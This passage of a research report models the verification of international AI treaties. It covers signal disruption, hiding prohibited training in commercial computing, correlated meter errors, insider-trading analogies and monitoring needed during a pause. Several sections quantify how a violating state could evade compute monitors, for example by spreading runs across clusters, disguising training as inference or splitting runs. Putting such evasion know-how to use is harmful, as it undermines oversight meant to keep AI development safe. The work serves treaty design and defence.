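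| Chance of disruption (β) | Cheating by states that can disrupt | Cheating by states that cannot | Total cheating | Alarms followed by punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.9% | 6.9% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 47% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 47% |
| 0.30 | 39% | 0% | 11.8% | 87% |
| 1 | 12% | – | 11.8% | 87% |

Punishment stays at 47% until β reaches about 0.118, then jumps to 87% because the monitor now has to deter states whose readings are random. Total cheating rises to 11.8% by the same point and stays there.

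Total cheating rises with β even though, by Proposition 2, no type of state cheats more. States that can disrupt cheat far more than states that cannot, and a higher β means there are more of them. The total must rise because an alarm is right 40% of the time in every row. A violator that scrambles its signal sets off the alarm only 50% of the time instead of 90%, so more violators are needed to keep the share of true alarms the same.

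When β rises from 0 to 0.3, cheating that escapes punishment rises from 4.0% to 6.6% of all cases, and the share of compliant states punished by mistake nearly doubles, from 4.7% to 8.7%. A monitor that looked only at its alarm records would struggle to notice these changes, because the share of alarms that are correct stays the same and the share of cases that set off an alarm falls slightly, from 15.5% to 14.7%.

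The result also depends on β being accurate. Suppose only 5% of states can disrupt, but everyone knows the monitor believes 30% can. States would then behave as in the row for 0.30, and only about 2% would cheat. Exaggerated suspicion therefore reduces cheating but harms innocent states, whereas a real spread of disruption technology increases cheating.

Even universal disruption leaves the monitor much better off than having no intelligence at all. Without a signal, the same payoffs would lead to cheating 40% of the time. A scrambled signal is still informative because it sets off the alarm five times as often as a compliant state's signal does. This result depends on the model's crude form of disruption. If a violator could match the compliant pattern, setting off the alarm only 10% of the time, the signal would give the monitor no information.

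### Why the ability is hard to give up

In the example, both sides would gain if everyone knew that disruption was impossible. When β falls from 0.3 to 0, the monitor's payoff rises from 0.88 to 0.93. A state that cannot disrupt then gets 0.58, slightly more than the 0.57 that either type got before. So a state that has the technology might offer to scrap it.

But the monitor should not believe the offer. If it did, it would punish after only 47% of alarms. A state that had secretly kept the technology could then cheat, scramble the signal and expect a payoff of 0.77, more than the 0.58 it would get by keeping its word. Ma and colleagues conclude that a state cannot credibly promise to switch the technology off. The promise would need a physical safeguard, such as the tamper-proof meter in the linear model.

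The monitor's suspicion does harm by changing what the states do, so the states have to know about it. Ma and colleagues give a counter-example in which only the monitor knows β. With probability 0.1, the monitor believes there is a 90% chance of disruption; otherwise, it believes there is a 10% chance. Its intelligence is 55% accurate. States that can disrupt always cheat, and the others cheat 38% of the time. The suspicious monitor always punishes and expects a payoff of 0.735, while the trusting monitor usually follows its signal and expects 0.611. Greater suspicion goes with a higher payoff here because the states cannot tell which monitor they face and so cannot adjust to it.

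The comparison makes the suspicious monitor look slightly better off than it is, because each monitor's payoff is calculated from its own belief, and a monitor that expects violators also expects to be right when it punishes. But the example does show that the main result needs β to be common knowledge, and real states can only guess how much a rival's intelligence service suspects. A monitor might also create uncertainty deliberately. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models cyberattacks and finds equilibria in which a defender gains by sending noisy signals about its ability to retaliate.

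The assumption that only violators disrupt monitoring does not fit Ma and colleagues' own example of disruption, Saddam Hussein. They say he disrupted American intelligence so that it concluded he had weapons of mass destruction when he had none. In their model, a state in his position would have wanted the signal left intact, so explaining his behavior requires different preferences. *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018) allows for a state without a bomb that wants to provoke an attack to win support at home and abroad. In the paper's equilibrium, a state may build no bomb, the enemy's intelligence may correctly report that there is none, and the enemy may attack anyway after the state refuses inspection. A treaty monitor that treated every scrambled reading as proof of cheating would be assuming that only violators have a motive to disrupt.

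### When better intelligence backfires

Ma and colleagues' claim that accurate intelligence helps both sides extends a result from *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017). In that paper's model, one nation wants a bomb, and its enemy can demand that it open its facilities or launch a strike based on imperfect intelligence. Nobody can disrupt the signal, so β is zero. More accurate intelligence raises both sides' payoffs because the enemy makes fewer mistaken attacks and needs to threaten less.

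With the payoffs of the worked example and β = 0.3, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% cuts cheating from 21% to 12%, and 99% accuracy cuts it to 1.3%. Greater accuracy helps by reducing false alarms from compliant states, which makes each remaining alarm stronger evidence of cheating. It does not help the monitor detect the cheaters, because in these cases they all scramble their signals.

With β = 0, improving accuracy from 51% to 55% raises both sides' payoffs, but it also raises cheating from 41% to 45%. A monitor with almost useless intelligence often punishes without any alarm, and when slightly better intelligence lets it do so less often, the state cheats more. Whether the improvement counts as a success depends on whether the treaty is meant to prevent violations or to spare both sides the harm from mistakes.

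*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) reaches a less reassuring conclusion about cyberattacks. In its model, any of several attackers may get a chance to strike a defender. The defender sees a signal that imperfectly indicates whether an attack occurred and who did it, and it wants to retaliate only against the guilty. An attacker strikes if the benefit exceeds the increase in its own risk of retaliation.

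The attackers affect one another through the defender's suspicions. Suppose a monitor finds a prohibited model that either of two states could equally well have trained. If each cheats 10% of the time, each is the culprit with probability 50%. If one starts to cheat 30% of the time, the probability that the other is guilty falls to 25%. A monitor that punishes only above 40% will then leave the other state alone, so that state can cheat more safely. MIT News gives the example of a defender that always blames Russia and China, and so gives North Korea and Iran impunity. But cheating does not increase without limit, because suspicion depends on how much states cheat relative to one another, and if they all doubled their cheating, none could hide behind the rest.

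In this model, some improvements in attribution always strengthen deterrence, such as reducing false alarms or making no accusation instead of accusing the wrong party, because the defender can then put more trust in the remaining accusations. Other improvements can weaken deterrence, such as detecting more attacks when the attacker is hard to identify, or pursuing too much certainty.

Baliga and colleagues show that strictly better information can leave a defender worse off even with a single suspect, if the defender cannot commit to a policy in advance. The number of suspects therefore does not explain their disagreement with Ma and colleagues. The two models differ in how information can improve. Ma and colleagues allow only two signals, alarm and no alarm, and a single number, α, that raises detection and reduces false alarms together, so any improvement makes an alarm more convincing.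 Baliga and colleagues allow evidence of many strengths, so an improvement can make some of it more convincing and the rest less so.

The payoffs in the worked example are enough to reproduce the effect. With α = 0.9 and no disruption, 6.9% of states cheat. Suppose the monitor then gains a new source, such as an informant inside the data centre, that turns some alarms into proof, so it has strictly more information than before. A violation now produces proof 30% of the time, an ambiguous alarm 60% of the time and nothing 10% of the time. A compliant state still sets off an ambiguous alarm 10% of the time and never produces proof.

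If cheating stayed at 6.9%, an ambiguous alarm would now be right only 31% of the time, because the proven cases no longer count among the ambiguous ones. The monitor would stop acting on ambiguous alarms, so a violator would face a 30% chance of punishment, and cheating would be worth 0.7, compared with 0.6 for complying. Cheating therefore rises until an ambiguous alarm is again right 40% of the time, which happens when 10% of states cheat. The monitor's payoff falls from 0.93 to 0.92. But once the source can prove more than 40% of violations, the threat of proof alone makes cheating worse than complying, and in this model the cheating stops.

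## Theory: hiding prohibited training inside commercial computing

In the models so far, a violator has to tamper with or scramble a signal. A state with a large AI industry may not need to, because its companies already do a lot of work that looks like prohibited training in the monitor's readings. This commercial cover requires no effort from the violator, earns money, grows with the industry, and exists in compliant states as well as violating ones. It is greatest where distinguishability is low (prohibited uses look like permitted ones) and integration is high (the technology is used throughout the civilian economy).

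### What cover changes in the earlier models

The linear model needs one new term. Let w be the amount by which legal, training-like work differs from what the monitor expected:

s = θ + w − a + ε

The monitor can subtract the legal work it expected but not the surprise w, so w acts as extra noise. If w has variance 2, it raises the total noise variance in the earlier example from 1 to 3. As with a worse sensor, the monitor learns less, the signal weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the state hides half a unit instead of one. A lack of tampering in a country with a big AI industry is therefore not very reassuring.

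Cover probably also lowers the concealment cost, c, because a falsely labeled job is easier to pass off among thousands of customers' jobs than in a nearly idle building. If c falls from 1 to 0.25 while the signal weight is 0.25, the state hides two units for $0.5 billion, twice as much as it hid for the same money without cover. Cover therefore increases jamming if c falls by a larger proportion than the signal weight, and reduces it if c falls by a smaller one. The noise itself may be profitable, since legal computing brings in revenue.

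The false-alarm rate changes too. In Ma and colleagues' model, only violators scramble their signals, so compliant states keep their 10% false-alarm rate. Suppose instead that legal work triples that rate to 30% while the detection rate stays at 90%. With the payoffs used earlier, the monitor punishes only if at least 40% of alarms are right. Cheating now has to reach 18% to meet that threshold, up from 6.9%. Universal scrambling by violators raised the cheating rate only to 11.8%. The share of compliant states that the monitor punishes by mistake also rises, from 4.7% to 15%.

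A monitor learns something about a state from discovering that it installed a scrambling device, but not from discovering that it has a thriving AI industry.

### How much cover can hide

Suppose a monitor compares the computing it measures with the computing that operators declare and can account for. In a compliant month, the gap between them is measurement error, which averages zero and follows a bell curve. An alarm set 1.645 standard deviations above zero will go off falsely in 5% of compliant months. A diversion exactly that large would set off the alarm only half the time, because the error is as likely to lower the reading as to raise it. For the monitor to catch a diversion 95% of the time, the diversion must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, or about 3.29 in total.

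Now suppose there are 100 clusters, and each cluster's reading has an error with a standard deviation of one unit, where a unit is 1% of what a cluster can compute in a month. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total error has a standard deviation of 10 units (the square root of 100). If every meter makes the same error, nothing cancels, and the standard deviation is 100 units.

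| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of total | Diversion caught 95% of the time | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 units | 33 units | 0.33% |
| 0.1 | 33 units | 109 units | 1.1% |
| 1 | 100 units | 329 units | 3.3% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the meters' errors more than triples the amount of training a violator can hide. Using separate meters therefore reduces that amount only if their errors are independent. A hundred meters of the same make, calibrated against the same reference, may not be much better than one. The monitor can cancel a shared error by comparing clusters, but a violator can defeat this comparison by spreading its training evenly across them.

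If each cluster has 10,000 H100s running at half speed, one unit is about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Independent errors then hide more than eight training runs of 10^24 FLOP every month, and a shared error hides about 85. A monitor that checks only the national total will therefore miss almost all prohibited training at the lower treaty limits.

Checking each cluster separately works better against a violator that uses only one. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes up 3.9 units of a single cluster, enough for that cluster's meter to detect it 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. But applying that test to 100 compliant clusters would produce five false alarms a month. If the monitor raises the alarm threshold so that the chance of any false alarm across all 100 is 5%, it detects the run about 72% of the time. A violator that spreads the run over all 100 clusters adds only 0.04 units to each, so the cluster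 tests have almost no chance of detecting it. If errors are independent, the test on the total raises an alarm about 10% of the time, compared with 5% when there is no hidden run.

If errors are also independent from month to month, adding up a year of readings lowers the smallest steady diversion the monitor can catch from 33 units a month to about 9.5, though the violator may have finished the model by then.

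Errors that scale with volume give a state a reason to expand its permitted activity. If each meter is wrong by a fixed percentage, doubling the size of every cluster doubles the diversion that the error can hide, while doubling the number of independently metered clusters increases it by only 41%. If all the meters share the same 1% error, the state needs about 30 units of legal computing for each unit it hides, compared with about 300 if the errors of 100 clusters are independent. Plutonium accounting at large civilian plants has the same problem, but the cover there is a costly by-product of the nuclear industry, whereas a state may build data centres at a profit.

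### An informed trader in a crowd

So far the violation has had a fixed size. A violator that can choose the size will probably commit a larger violation when it has more cover, and finance has a standard model of that choice. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models an insider who knows an asset's true value and trades among people who buy and sell at random. Neither this paper nor the other finance papers below discuss treaties, so applying their results to treaties is extrapolation.

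In the simplest version there is one round of trading. The asset's value v has a mean of m and a standard deviation of h. Uninformed traders place a random total order u, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The insider sees v but not u, and orders x. Market makers see only the sum x + u, and set the price equal to the value they expect given that sum:

price = m + λ(x + u)

Here λ is again the signal weight. The insider expects a profit of (v − m − λx)x, which is greatest when x = (v − m)/2λ. A larger order would earn a profit on more units but push the price further against the insider. The market makers know this rule and choose λ accordingly. The two conditions fit together only if:

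x = (σ/h)(v − m) and λ = h/2σ

The insider's expected profit is then σh/2. The insider's orders have the same variance as the uninformed ones, whatever the value of σ, so the market makers always see a sum whose variance is half information and half noise. The price therefore halves their initial variance about v. The next table sets h = 1.

| Background noise (σ) | Insider's order per unit of v − m | Signal weight | Share of information revealed | Expected profit | Error in estimating the order |
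|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 50% | 1 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.125 | 50% | 2 | 2.83 |

For a treaty, let v be the value to the state of a unit of prohibited training, x the amount it runs, and u the unexplained variation in commercial computing that provides cover. Suppose the penalty per unit rises smoothly with the monitor's suspicion, as the price does. Doubling the cover then doubles the prohibited training, but the monitor learns as much about the state's motive as before, because the larger programme is just as visible against the background. In the linear model, the programme stayed the same size, so extra cover left the monitor knowing less.

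This does not help the monitor. The standard deviation of its error in estimating the amount of cheating, shown in the last column, doubles when the cover doubles. An inspectorate that judged itself by the share of variation it could explain would report no decline in its performance while violations doubled.

Kyle notes that the insider must be indifferent to risk for extra noise to leave prices no less stable. A government that fears exposure would presumably increase its cheating by less than its cover increased. It would then cheat less than the table suggests, but the monitor would learn a smaller share of what it wants to know.

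With many rounds of trading, the insider spreads the orders out, so the price reflects the information gradually, and fully by the end. A treaty monitor in the same position would eventually learn everything, but some of it only as the training run finished.

### Disclosure creates deliberate noise

If a violator hides by mixing violations with legal activity, an obvious response is to make it report its own activity separately. Securities law does something similar by requiring company insiders to publish their trades after the fact. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) found that such a rule speeds up the discovery of the true price and lowers insiders' profits, but also leads insiders to disguise their trades.

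Kyle's trading rule fails when insiders must disclose their orders. Under the rule, each value of the asset produces a different order, so the first published order would reveal the value. Market makers who believed they knew the value would stop adjusting the price to later orders. An insider could then publish one misleading order and trade without limit at the wrong price. According to *Mandatory Disclosure in Oligopolistic Market Making* (2026), this would yield infinite profits, so the strategy cannot be an equilibrium. The insider therefore has to add random noise to the orders.

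*Kyle Meets Friedman*, by Yan, Yang and colleagues, gives formulas for how much noise the insider adds. With two rounds of trading, and all the insider's information available at the start, the insider adds noise in the first round with half the variance of the uninformed orders. The insider adds none in the second round because there is nothing left to protect. Disclosure raises the share of information revealed after the first round from 31% to 50%, and reduces total expected profit by about a fifth, from 0.878 to 0.707 (in units of σh).

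The treaty counterpart is a monthly log of chip use that operators must submit. If the analogy holds, accurate logs would lead a violator to switch from hiding behind commercial computing to adding strategic noise, such as jobs of random length. As with tampering after a sensor upgrade, more erratic workloads would not prove that the reporting rule had failed, because the rule could also be reducing the gains from cheating.

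A state might add no noise if its log is vague. Under Yan and colleagues' condition, the insider in the two-round case adds noise only if the error variance of the published figure is less than half the variance of the uninformed orders. (Solving their equilibrium equations directly gives a limit nearer 0.62.) Orderly workloads could therefore mean that the state is honest, or that its reports are too imprecise to expose prohibited training.

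In their model, if background noise has twice the standard deviation in the second of two rounds, the insider uses 20% of the available information in the first round and 80% in the second. Similarly, a violator with a flexible schedule would probably wait until commercial computing was least predictable, perhaps around the launch of a popular product.

All this assumes the published trades are genuine. An exchange records every trade itself, whereas a monitor that receives a log of chip use has to check whether the listed jobs ran.

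### Where the analogy with markets fails

In Kyle's model, every extra unit the insider trades moves the price a little, which restrains the insider in proportion, unlike the all-or-nothing sanctions discussed earlier. Suppose a monitor imposes a single sanction and sets the alarm level to keep false alarms at 5%. Suppose also that each unit of prohibited training is worth 1 to the state, the sanction reduces its payoff by 10, and it has enough chips for at most 8 units.

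| Standard deviation of cover | Prohibited training | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 12% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 4 | 8 | 64% |

With a standard deviation of 1, the state does not cheat. At 4, it uses every chip it has and accepts that it will probably trigger the alarm. Kyle's model would predict a fourfold increase in cheating over the same range. Under an all-or-nothing sanction, growth in commercial computing could have little effect on cheating for years and then a very large one.

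A state also chooses how much secret training to run, and can choose none, whereas the insider in Kyle's model is given information about an asset's value. The insider can always exploit that information, by buying if the asset is worth more than expected and selling if it is worth less. A state has no equivalent of selling, because it cannot run a negative amount of training. Kyle's formulas therefore describe how cheating scales with cover among states that intend to cheat, but not how many states the monitoring deters.

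Kyle's insider also has no fear of prosecution. *Wealth or Stealth?* (Ma, Xia and Zhang, 2025) adds a regulator whose chance of successful prosecution rises with the size of the insider's trade and falls as the number of ordinary traders grows. When that number, N, is large, the insider's trade grows in proportion to N^γ. γ matches the rate at which a bigger crowd obscures an investigation, up to a maximum of one half, the value in Kyle's model. Ma, Xia and Zhang fitted the model to data on 320 people whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged between 1980 and 1989, and estimated γ at 0.21 to 0.30.

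At γ = 0.25, the crowd must grow sixteenfold to double the violation, compared with fourfold in Kyle's model. The estimate is based on insiders whom the regulator caught, who may have been less careful than the rest, and on an assumed size for ordinary trades. Still, it suggests that fear of punishment makes violators use their cover sparingly, and a state would probably do the same.

Ma and colleagues also argue that the number of traders provides the cover, rather than their trading volume, because investigators examine accounts one at a time. Applied to computing, a thousand small companies that each train their own models would hide a violator better than one giant company using the same number of chips. In the meter example, volume mattered because the monitor was measuring totals. Whether the number of companies or their total computing provides the cover therefore depends on whether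 inspectors examine individual jobs or aggregate readings.

Qiao and Xia (2026), in *Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk*, study enforcement that continues while the insider trades. They find that trading may intensify near the end of the period, when little time remains for prosecution. For a treaty, that would mean watching most closely as a suspected run nears completion or as the treaty nears expiry, when little time remains to respond. Qiao and Xia also find that higher penalties do not make up for a less diligent regulator.

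### Training disguised as inference

A violator can use commercial computing as cover in two ways, which need different remedies. One is to pass off training as inference. The two jobs differ physically, because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging large updates to its weights, while chips that generate text for users can work with far less traffic between them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes to exploit that difference by dividing a data centre into small groups of chips, for example 128 each, with fast links within groups and very slow links between them. Text inference would continue almost as normal, but large-scale training across groups would be impractical. Inspectors could check the wiring and install cameras without seeing any code. In the models, this bandwidth limit raises the concealment cost. It also hinders some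 legal work, since services that handle images or video may need more bandwidth than it allows. New training methods that need less communication could get round the limit.

Another approach reduces the noise variance. An inspector reviews the code for an approved inference job while measuring the power it draws, and later readings need only match that baseline. Without this temporary access to code, Scher and Thiergart expect a state to fool many tests based on power or network traffic, for instance by slowing training by 20% to make it look like inference. They think a well-resourced state could accept that slowdown.

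### Prohibited training among permitted training

Even a meter that identified training perfectly would be of little use if the state also did a lot of legal training. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a run that will stop at 0.9 × 10^24 and one that will continue to 1.1 × 10^24 can look identical until the first one stops. The monitor has to establish how much computing each job used in total, and whether jobs that appear separate are parts of the same run.

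Scher and Thiergart's remedy is to account for chip-hours. Operators keep a register of every job, and the monitor re-runs some of them in a data centre that both sides trust, to confirm that they took place as declared. The operator then has to show that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. In a cluster of 10,000 H100s running at half speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP uses only 3.9% of a month's computing, so the monitor would have to account for more than 96% of that month's computing.

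Random checks make the monitor's task easier if a re-run always exposes a false entry. A violator that hides a 10^24 run behind false entries has falsified 3.9% of its register. If the monitor re-runs 77 equal-sized pieces of declared work chosen at random, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece. If the violator spreads the run over 100 clusters, the false share falls to 0.039% and the monitor needs about 7,800 checks for the same chance. Each check requires access to code and model weights, which Scher and Thiergart think governments may come to guard as closely as the location of nuclear weapons.

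The violator can also split one large run among sites that each look too small to matter. Scher and Thiergart warn that progress in distributed training may let several sites of around 5,000 chips carry out a large run together, so a monitor that exempts small data centres could miss part of such a run. Under the draft agreement described earlier, a run at the prohibited limit could be split into 100 pieces of 10^22 FLOP, each at the bottom of the range that needs approval. The monitor would also need to register small sites and measure or limit the traffic between them.

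The draft agreement gives violators less cover of this kind than a simple ban would, because it also monitors permitted training runs in the range below the limit. It does not restrict existing AI services, so a violator would have more reason to disguise its training as inference.

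## Theory: how much monitoring deters cheating

A monitor can deter a violation it would probably miss, provided the violator would lose enough if caught. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses a game-theoretic model to work out how much monitoring two rivals need during a pause in AI development, and whether they would be willing to pay for it. The model leaves out the possibilities that violators may hide and that inspections may expose secrets, both of which could change the answer.

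### The agreement game

In the game, a leader and a follower six months behind it both stop making their AI models more capable, but continue safety research. This is stricter than the reference case, which allows smaller training runs. A violator is a country that secretly keeps advancing. Each country's payoff depends on what both of them do:

| Outcome for a country | Symbol | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
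| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond in time | T | 3.2 |
| Both pause | C | 2.5 |
| Both advance | R | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | S | 0.6 |

Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to a country and strategic control another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one gets away with a secret advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. If both pause, each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Gan invented these inputs and says no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

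Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0. Now let m be the monitoring intensity, the expected number of true findings per month while a violation is under way. Let w be the response window, the number of months in which a finding still gives the other country time to restart its own programme. Findings arrive at random, so the chance of none arriving within the window is e^(−mw). A violator that is found in time gets R, and one that is not gets T. Cheating is therefore worth:

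R + e^(−mw) × (T − R)

A country complies if this is no more than C, which requires:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R))

ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. With the payoffs above it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.

Monitoring also has an upper limit. It costs each country η per unit of m, and a country will refuse to sign if monitoring would cost it more than it gains by avoiding a race. So m can be at most (C − R)/η. Gan sets η at 27, which makes the limit 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings per month.

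At the start of the pause, both countries have a window of 12 months, so deterrence requires 0.383/12, or 0.0319, findings per month. At that rate, the monitor would take 31 months on average to find a violation and would have only a 32% chance of finding it within those 12 months. That is just enough to deter cheating, because a 32% chance of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2 give an expected payoff of 2.5, the same as complying.

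The monitoring that deters a calculating government would therefore do little to stop one that cheated anyway. To cut a violator's chance of success from 68% to 10%, the monitor would need 0.192 findings per month, more than three times the ceiling. Even at the ceiling, it would have only a 49% chance of catching a violator in time. Such an agreement relies on both governments weighing the risks as the game assumes.

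Deterrence also requires a credible threat: after a finding, the innocent country must prefer restarting and racing (valued at 1.0) to waiting (0.6). Gan's separate simulation of AI development puts the chance of catastrophe in a race much higher, at 80%. At that risk, the leader would rather wait, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement would then be workable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

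### Why the window shrinks

Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A secret programme that starts later has more chips and takes less time to catch up with the paused leader, so the response window shrinks even though the visible gap between the two countries stays the same. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at once, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two years.

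Deterrence requires more monitoring as the window shrinks, but the amount of monitoring the countries are willing to pay for stays the same. The two amounts are equal at month 18.9 of the pause, when the window is 6.89 months long. After that, the countries could still deter each other, but neither would pay for the monitoring required.

The agreement's end date depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8 of a planned 36, while doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting at all. The agreement ends at month 14.8 if the leader takes one month to restart after a finding, and at month 10.9 if it takes two. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. A verified promise by both sides to do the same safety research would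 make cooperation more valuable and extend the agreement to month 25.5.

The window also depends on what a violator has to achieve. Gan assumes that the leader loses its strategic position once the follower overtakes it. In the simulation, though, a leader that waits out the whole pause still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, because its research is much faster. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating, and the window would need to be recalculated.

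### Adding concealment

Gan assumes every finding is true and public, so the monitor never accuses an innocent country. Even a few mistakes would make deterrence harder. Suppose a complying country has a 10% chance of a false finding that restarts the race. Compliance is then worth 2.35 instead of 2.5, so the chance of catching a violator in time has to rise from 32% to 39%. The ceiling on monitoring also falls, from 0.0556 to 0.05, because a less reliable agreement is worth less to both countries.

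Violators in the game also do nothing to hide. The following extension, which is not in Gan's paper, adds concealment. Suppose that hiding suppresses a share κ of the findings that the monitor would otherwise make. A monitor that pays for an intensity of m then gets only m(1 − κ), so deterrence requires:

m ≥ ξ / (w(1 − κ))

Hiding may also slow the violator down. If it stretches the timetable by a factor z, the monitor has a window of zw instead of w, and the requirement becomes:

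m ≥ ξ / (zw(1 − κ))

The next table applies these formulas to Gan's example, with the same κ and z for both countries. The last two columns show the largest share of findings a violator could suppress before the necessary monitoring exceeds the ceiling of 0.0556.

| Month of pause | Window (months) | Monitoring needed, no hiding | Monitoring needed, κ = 30% | Largest κ, no delay (z = 1) | Largest κ, 25% delay (z = 1.25) |
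|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.046 | 43% | 54% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 0.053 | 33% | 46% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 0.064 | 20% | 36% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 0.077 | 3% | 22% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.095 | none | 4% |

The agreement can withstand a good deal of hiding at the start but almost none by month 18. If violators can suppress 30% of findings without delay, cooperation ends at about month 7 instead of month 18.9. Suppressing half of findings has the same effect as doubling the price of monitoring, so the agreement could not start.

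All this assumes that the monitor knows κ and buys enough monitoring to compensate. Suppose instead that it expects no concealment and, at the start of the pause, buys only the minimum needed to deter cheating, but the violator suppresses 20% of findings. The chance of a timely finding falls from 32% to 26%, and cheating becomes worth 2.62, more than the 2.5 from complying. The monitor would not notice its mistake, because it would also expect few findings from a country that complied. Allowing for 20% concealment would raise each country's monitoring costs from 0.86 to 1.08, out of the 1.5 that it gains from cooperation.

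Hiding helps the violator only if z(1 − κ) is less than 1. For example, running chips at 80% of full speed makes a training run 25% longer, so the slowdown has to suppress more than 20% of findings to be worthwhile. Otherwise, the extra months of exposure outweigh the lower monthly risk.

But slowing the chips may slow the whole programme by less. In Gan's calibration, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from absorbing what the leader already knows, which takes few chips. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing, so a follower that gave up about 44% of its research chips would lose a quarter of its own research speed. Its catch-up time would lengthen only from 12 months to 13.5. Hiding that caused this delay would be worthwhile if it suppressed just 11% of findings. A rival that relied on its own research would lose more time and would need a more effective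 hiding method to make up for it.

### When monitoring buys concealment

So far κ has been fixed, but a violator can choose how much to spend on hiding. The payoffs in Gan's game show how that choice depends on the monitoring. The next table gives the most a violator would spend at the start of the pause to suppress half or all of the findings, assuming that hiding causes no delay.

| Monitoring intensity | Payoff from cheating without hiding | Value of suppressing half | Value of suppressing all |
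|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.016 | 2.82 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 0.032 (minimum for deterrence) | 2.50 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| 0.056 (ceiling) | 2.13 | 0.08 | 0.70 |

When monitoring is below the minimum needed for deterrence, the state cheats whether or not it can hide, and more monitoring makes it willing to give up more to hide. Above the minimum, a state that could not hide would comply and receive a payoff of 2.5, so hiding is worth only what the state can gain beyond 2.5 by hiding and cheating. More monitoring then makes partial concealment less valuable. If suppressing half of the findings reduced its payoff by 0.1, a state would hide and cheat at a monitoring intensity of 0.032 but comply at 0.056.

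Complete concealment, by contrast, is worth 0.70 at any monitoring intensity above the minimum, so more of the same monitoring does not discourage it. The monitor has to find another kind of signal or make hiding more expensive.

Baha (2022), in *Dynamic monitoring of adaptive fraud*, models a violator and a monitor who can each keep developing new technology. The paper is about fraud, smuggling and cyberattacks, but its set-up fits a treaty fairly well. The violator can pay a fixed cost for technology that makes its violations undetectable, and the monitor can pay to develop technology that detects them again. Whichever side invested last has the advantage. The violator knows which side that is, but the monitor has to guess from its record of detections. The longer the monitor goes without finding anything, the more it suspects that it has fallen behind, until it pays for an upgrade.

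If undetectable cheating is only slightly more profitable than detectable cheating, neither side invests, which Baha calls an entente. If the difference is larger, the result is either an endless arms race or one where the violator always hides and the monitor stops trying to catch up.

In the arms race, the monitor's upgrades have to come just often enough to make hiding break even. Let F be the cost of a hiding technology, G the yearly gain from being undetectable and r the yearly discount rate. The time from the start of a cycle to the monitor's upgrade, if it detects nothing in between, is then:

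t = (1/r) × ln(G / (G − rF))

Suppose F is 10 and r is 10%. If G is below 1, the violator does not hide. The monitor upgrades after 6.9 years without a detection if G is 2, and after 2.9 years if G is 4. Doubling the gain from hiding therefore more than halves the useful life of each detection technology.

Heavier penalties increase G, because they reduce the profit from detectable cheating but leave the profit from undetectable cheating unchanged. Baha finds that heavier penalties make detectable violations smaller but shorten the cycle, and that beyond some point they can increase average cheating. More monitoring has the same drawback if it raises the expected penalty.

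The monitor does better if it detects violations more often and lowers the penalty so that the violator's expected loss stays the same. The violator then has no more reason to hide than before, but the monitor learns sooner whether its technology still works. In Baha's equilibrium, the violator invests in hiding less often and is no worse off, and the monitor is better off. Reducing the profit from both kinds of cheating also makes the arms race less intense. A treaty might do this by making a secretly trained model less useful to its owner.

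Baha warns against judging a policy by the number of violations detected, since stricter monitoring can lead violators to hide their violations. The model assumes that a hiding technology works perfectly until the monitor's next upgrade and then not at all, whereas real concealment is probably partial and becomes less effective over time. The paper is an unfinished draft. Baha writes that an arms race is worth having when detection technology is cheap and hiding technology is expensive, but the inequality in the formal condition on hiding technology is reversed.

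*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models the same race more simply. Technologies that help states build nuclear weapons secretly have a score that starts at 20 and rises smoothly towards 120. Detection technologies start at 50 and improve in occasional jumps, to 59 over ten years, or to 82 with a crash programme. Whether a monitor detects a secret programme depends largely on which score is higher, but the chance of detection never falls below 10%. States attempt such programmes at a total rate of 5% a year, or up to four times that in versions where a large advantage for concealment encourages them.

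| Growth of concealment technology | Expected undetected attempts in 10 years | With crash detection programme |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (doubles in 36 months) | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Medium (doubles in 25 months) | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Fast (doubles in 7 months) | 0.40 | 0.39 |
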